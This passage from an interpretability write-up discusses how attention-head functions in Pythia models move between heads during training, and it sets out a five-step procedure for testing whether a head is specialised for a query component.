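Matching directions also has limits. The method found no pieces that stood out in the link between a previous-token head and an induction head. It identified L8H3 as another strong partner of the mover head, but the researchers could not tell from the weights what L8H3 does, so they had to run it on text. L8H3 attended strongly from "eating" to an earlier "pork", but much less from "drinking" to "pork". When they amplified its signal, the mover head attended slightly more to the same words on average, but the results varied between examples.

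### When a function moves to another head

A specialised head can also lose its function during training. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that L15H7 and L15H2 controlled agreement at step 2,000, when the model already chose the right verb for both sentences in 99% of pairs. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head and remained so until training ended at step 143,000, while L15H2 kept a smaller role.

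The neurons that detect whether a subject is singular or plural changed much less. Of the 21 most important at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most important at the end, but their information reached the verb through a different head.

The researchers also examined ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410M, trained from different seeds. None had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000.

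Yao and colleagues didn't measure query or key norms, but such a shift could leave norms that no longer reflect a head's current function. Because weight decay is slow, a head might keep a large norm for some time after losing the function that produced it. Measuring both norms and ablation effects at a series of checkpoints would show how long the norm stays large.

### A test procedure for a concentrated head

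When one head holds most of a query component's norm, as L1H3 does for the verb component q:308, a full test of whether the head is specialised in that component's function has five steps.

1. Establish a baseline. Compare the head's norm share with the 0.19 that the largest of six heads averages by chance, and with its share of the layer's remaining query weights. To correct for rescaling, divide the component's norm in each head by the norm of that head's query block.

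2. Measure the interactions. Calculate the unstandardised interaction strength between the component and every key component, in every head and at a range of distances. Repeat this on real text and subtract whatever a pair adds equally to all the available keys. If the strongest remaining interactions are in another head, test that head too.

3. Remove the component's slice from the chosen head alone, then from the other heads alone, and finally from all of them. (The ablation of q:316 in layer 1 covered only the last case.) Measure the change in the correct token's log-probability, both where the function should matter and on ordinary text. As a control, remove slices of other components with similar norms from the same head. The function belongs mainly to the chosen head if removing its slice does nearly all the damage and removing the others does almost none. If only the full removal does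 much damage, the heads are redundant. Large damage from both partial removals means that the function needs several heads. To test sufficiency, swap the chosen head's output between paired sentences that differ only in the feature of interest.

4. Search for the same function elsewhere. Measure how strongly every other head attends to the target tokens, including heads in other layers, and measure again after removing the chosen head in case another takes over. Remove promising heads in pairs as well as separately. Test the chosen head on other functions and on different kinds of text, such as code, to see what else it does.

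5. Repeat the work with a second seed. A new decomposition of the same model shows whether the component's concentration depends on the decomposition run. A newly trained model, with its heads matched to the original's by attention pattern, shows whether the arrangement recurs.
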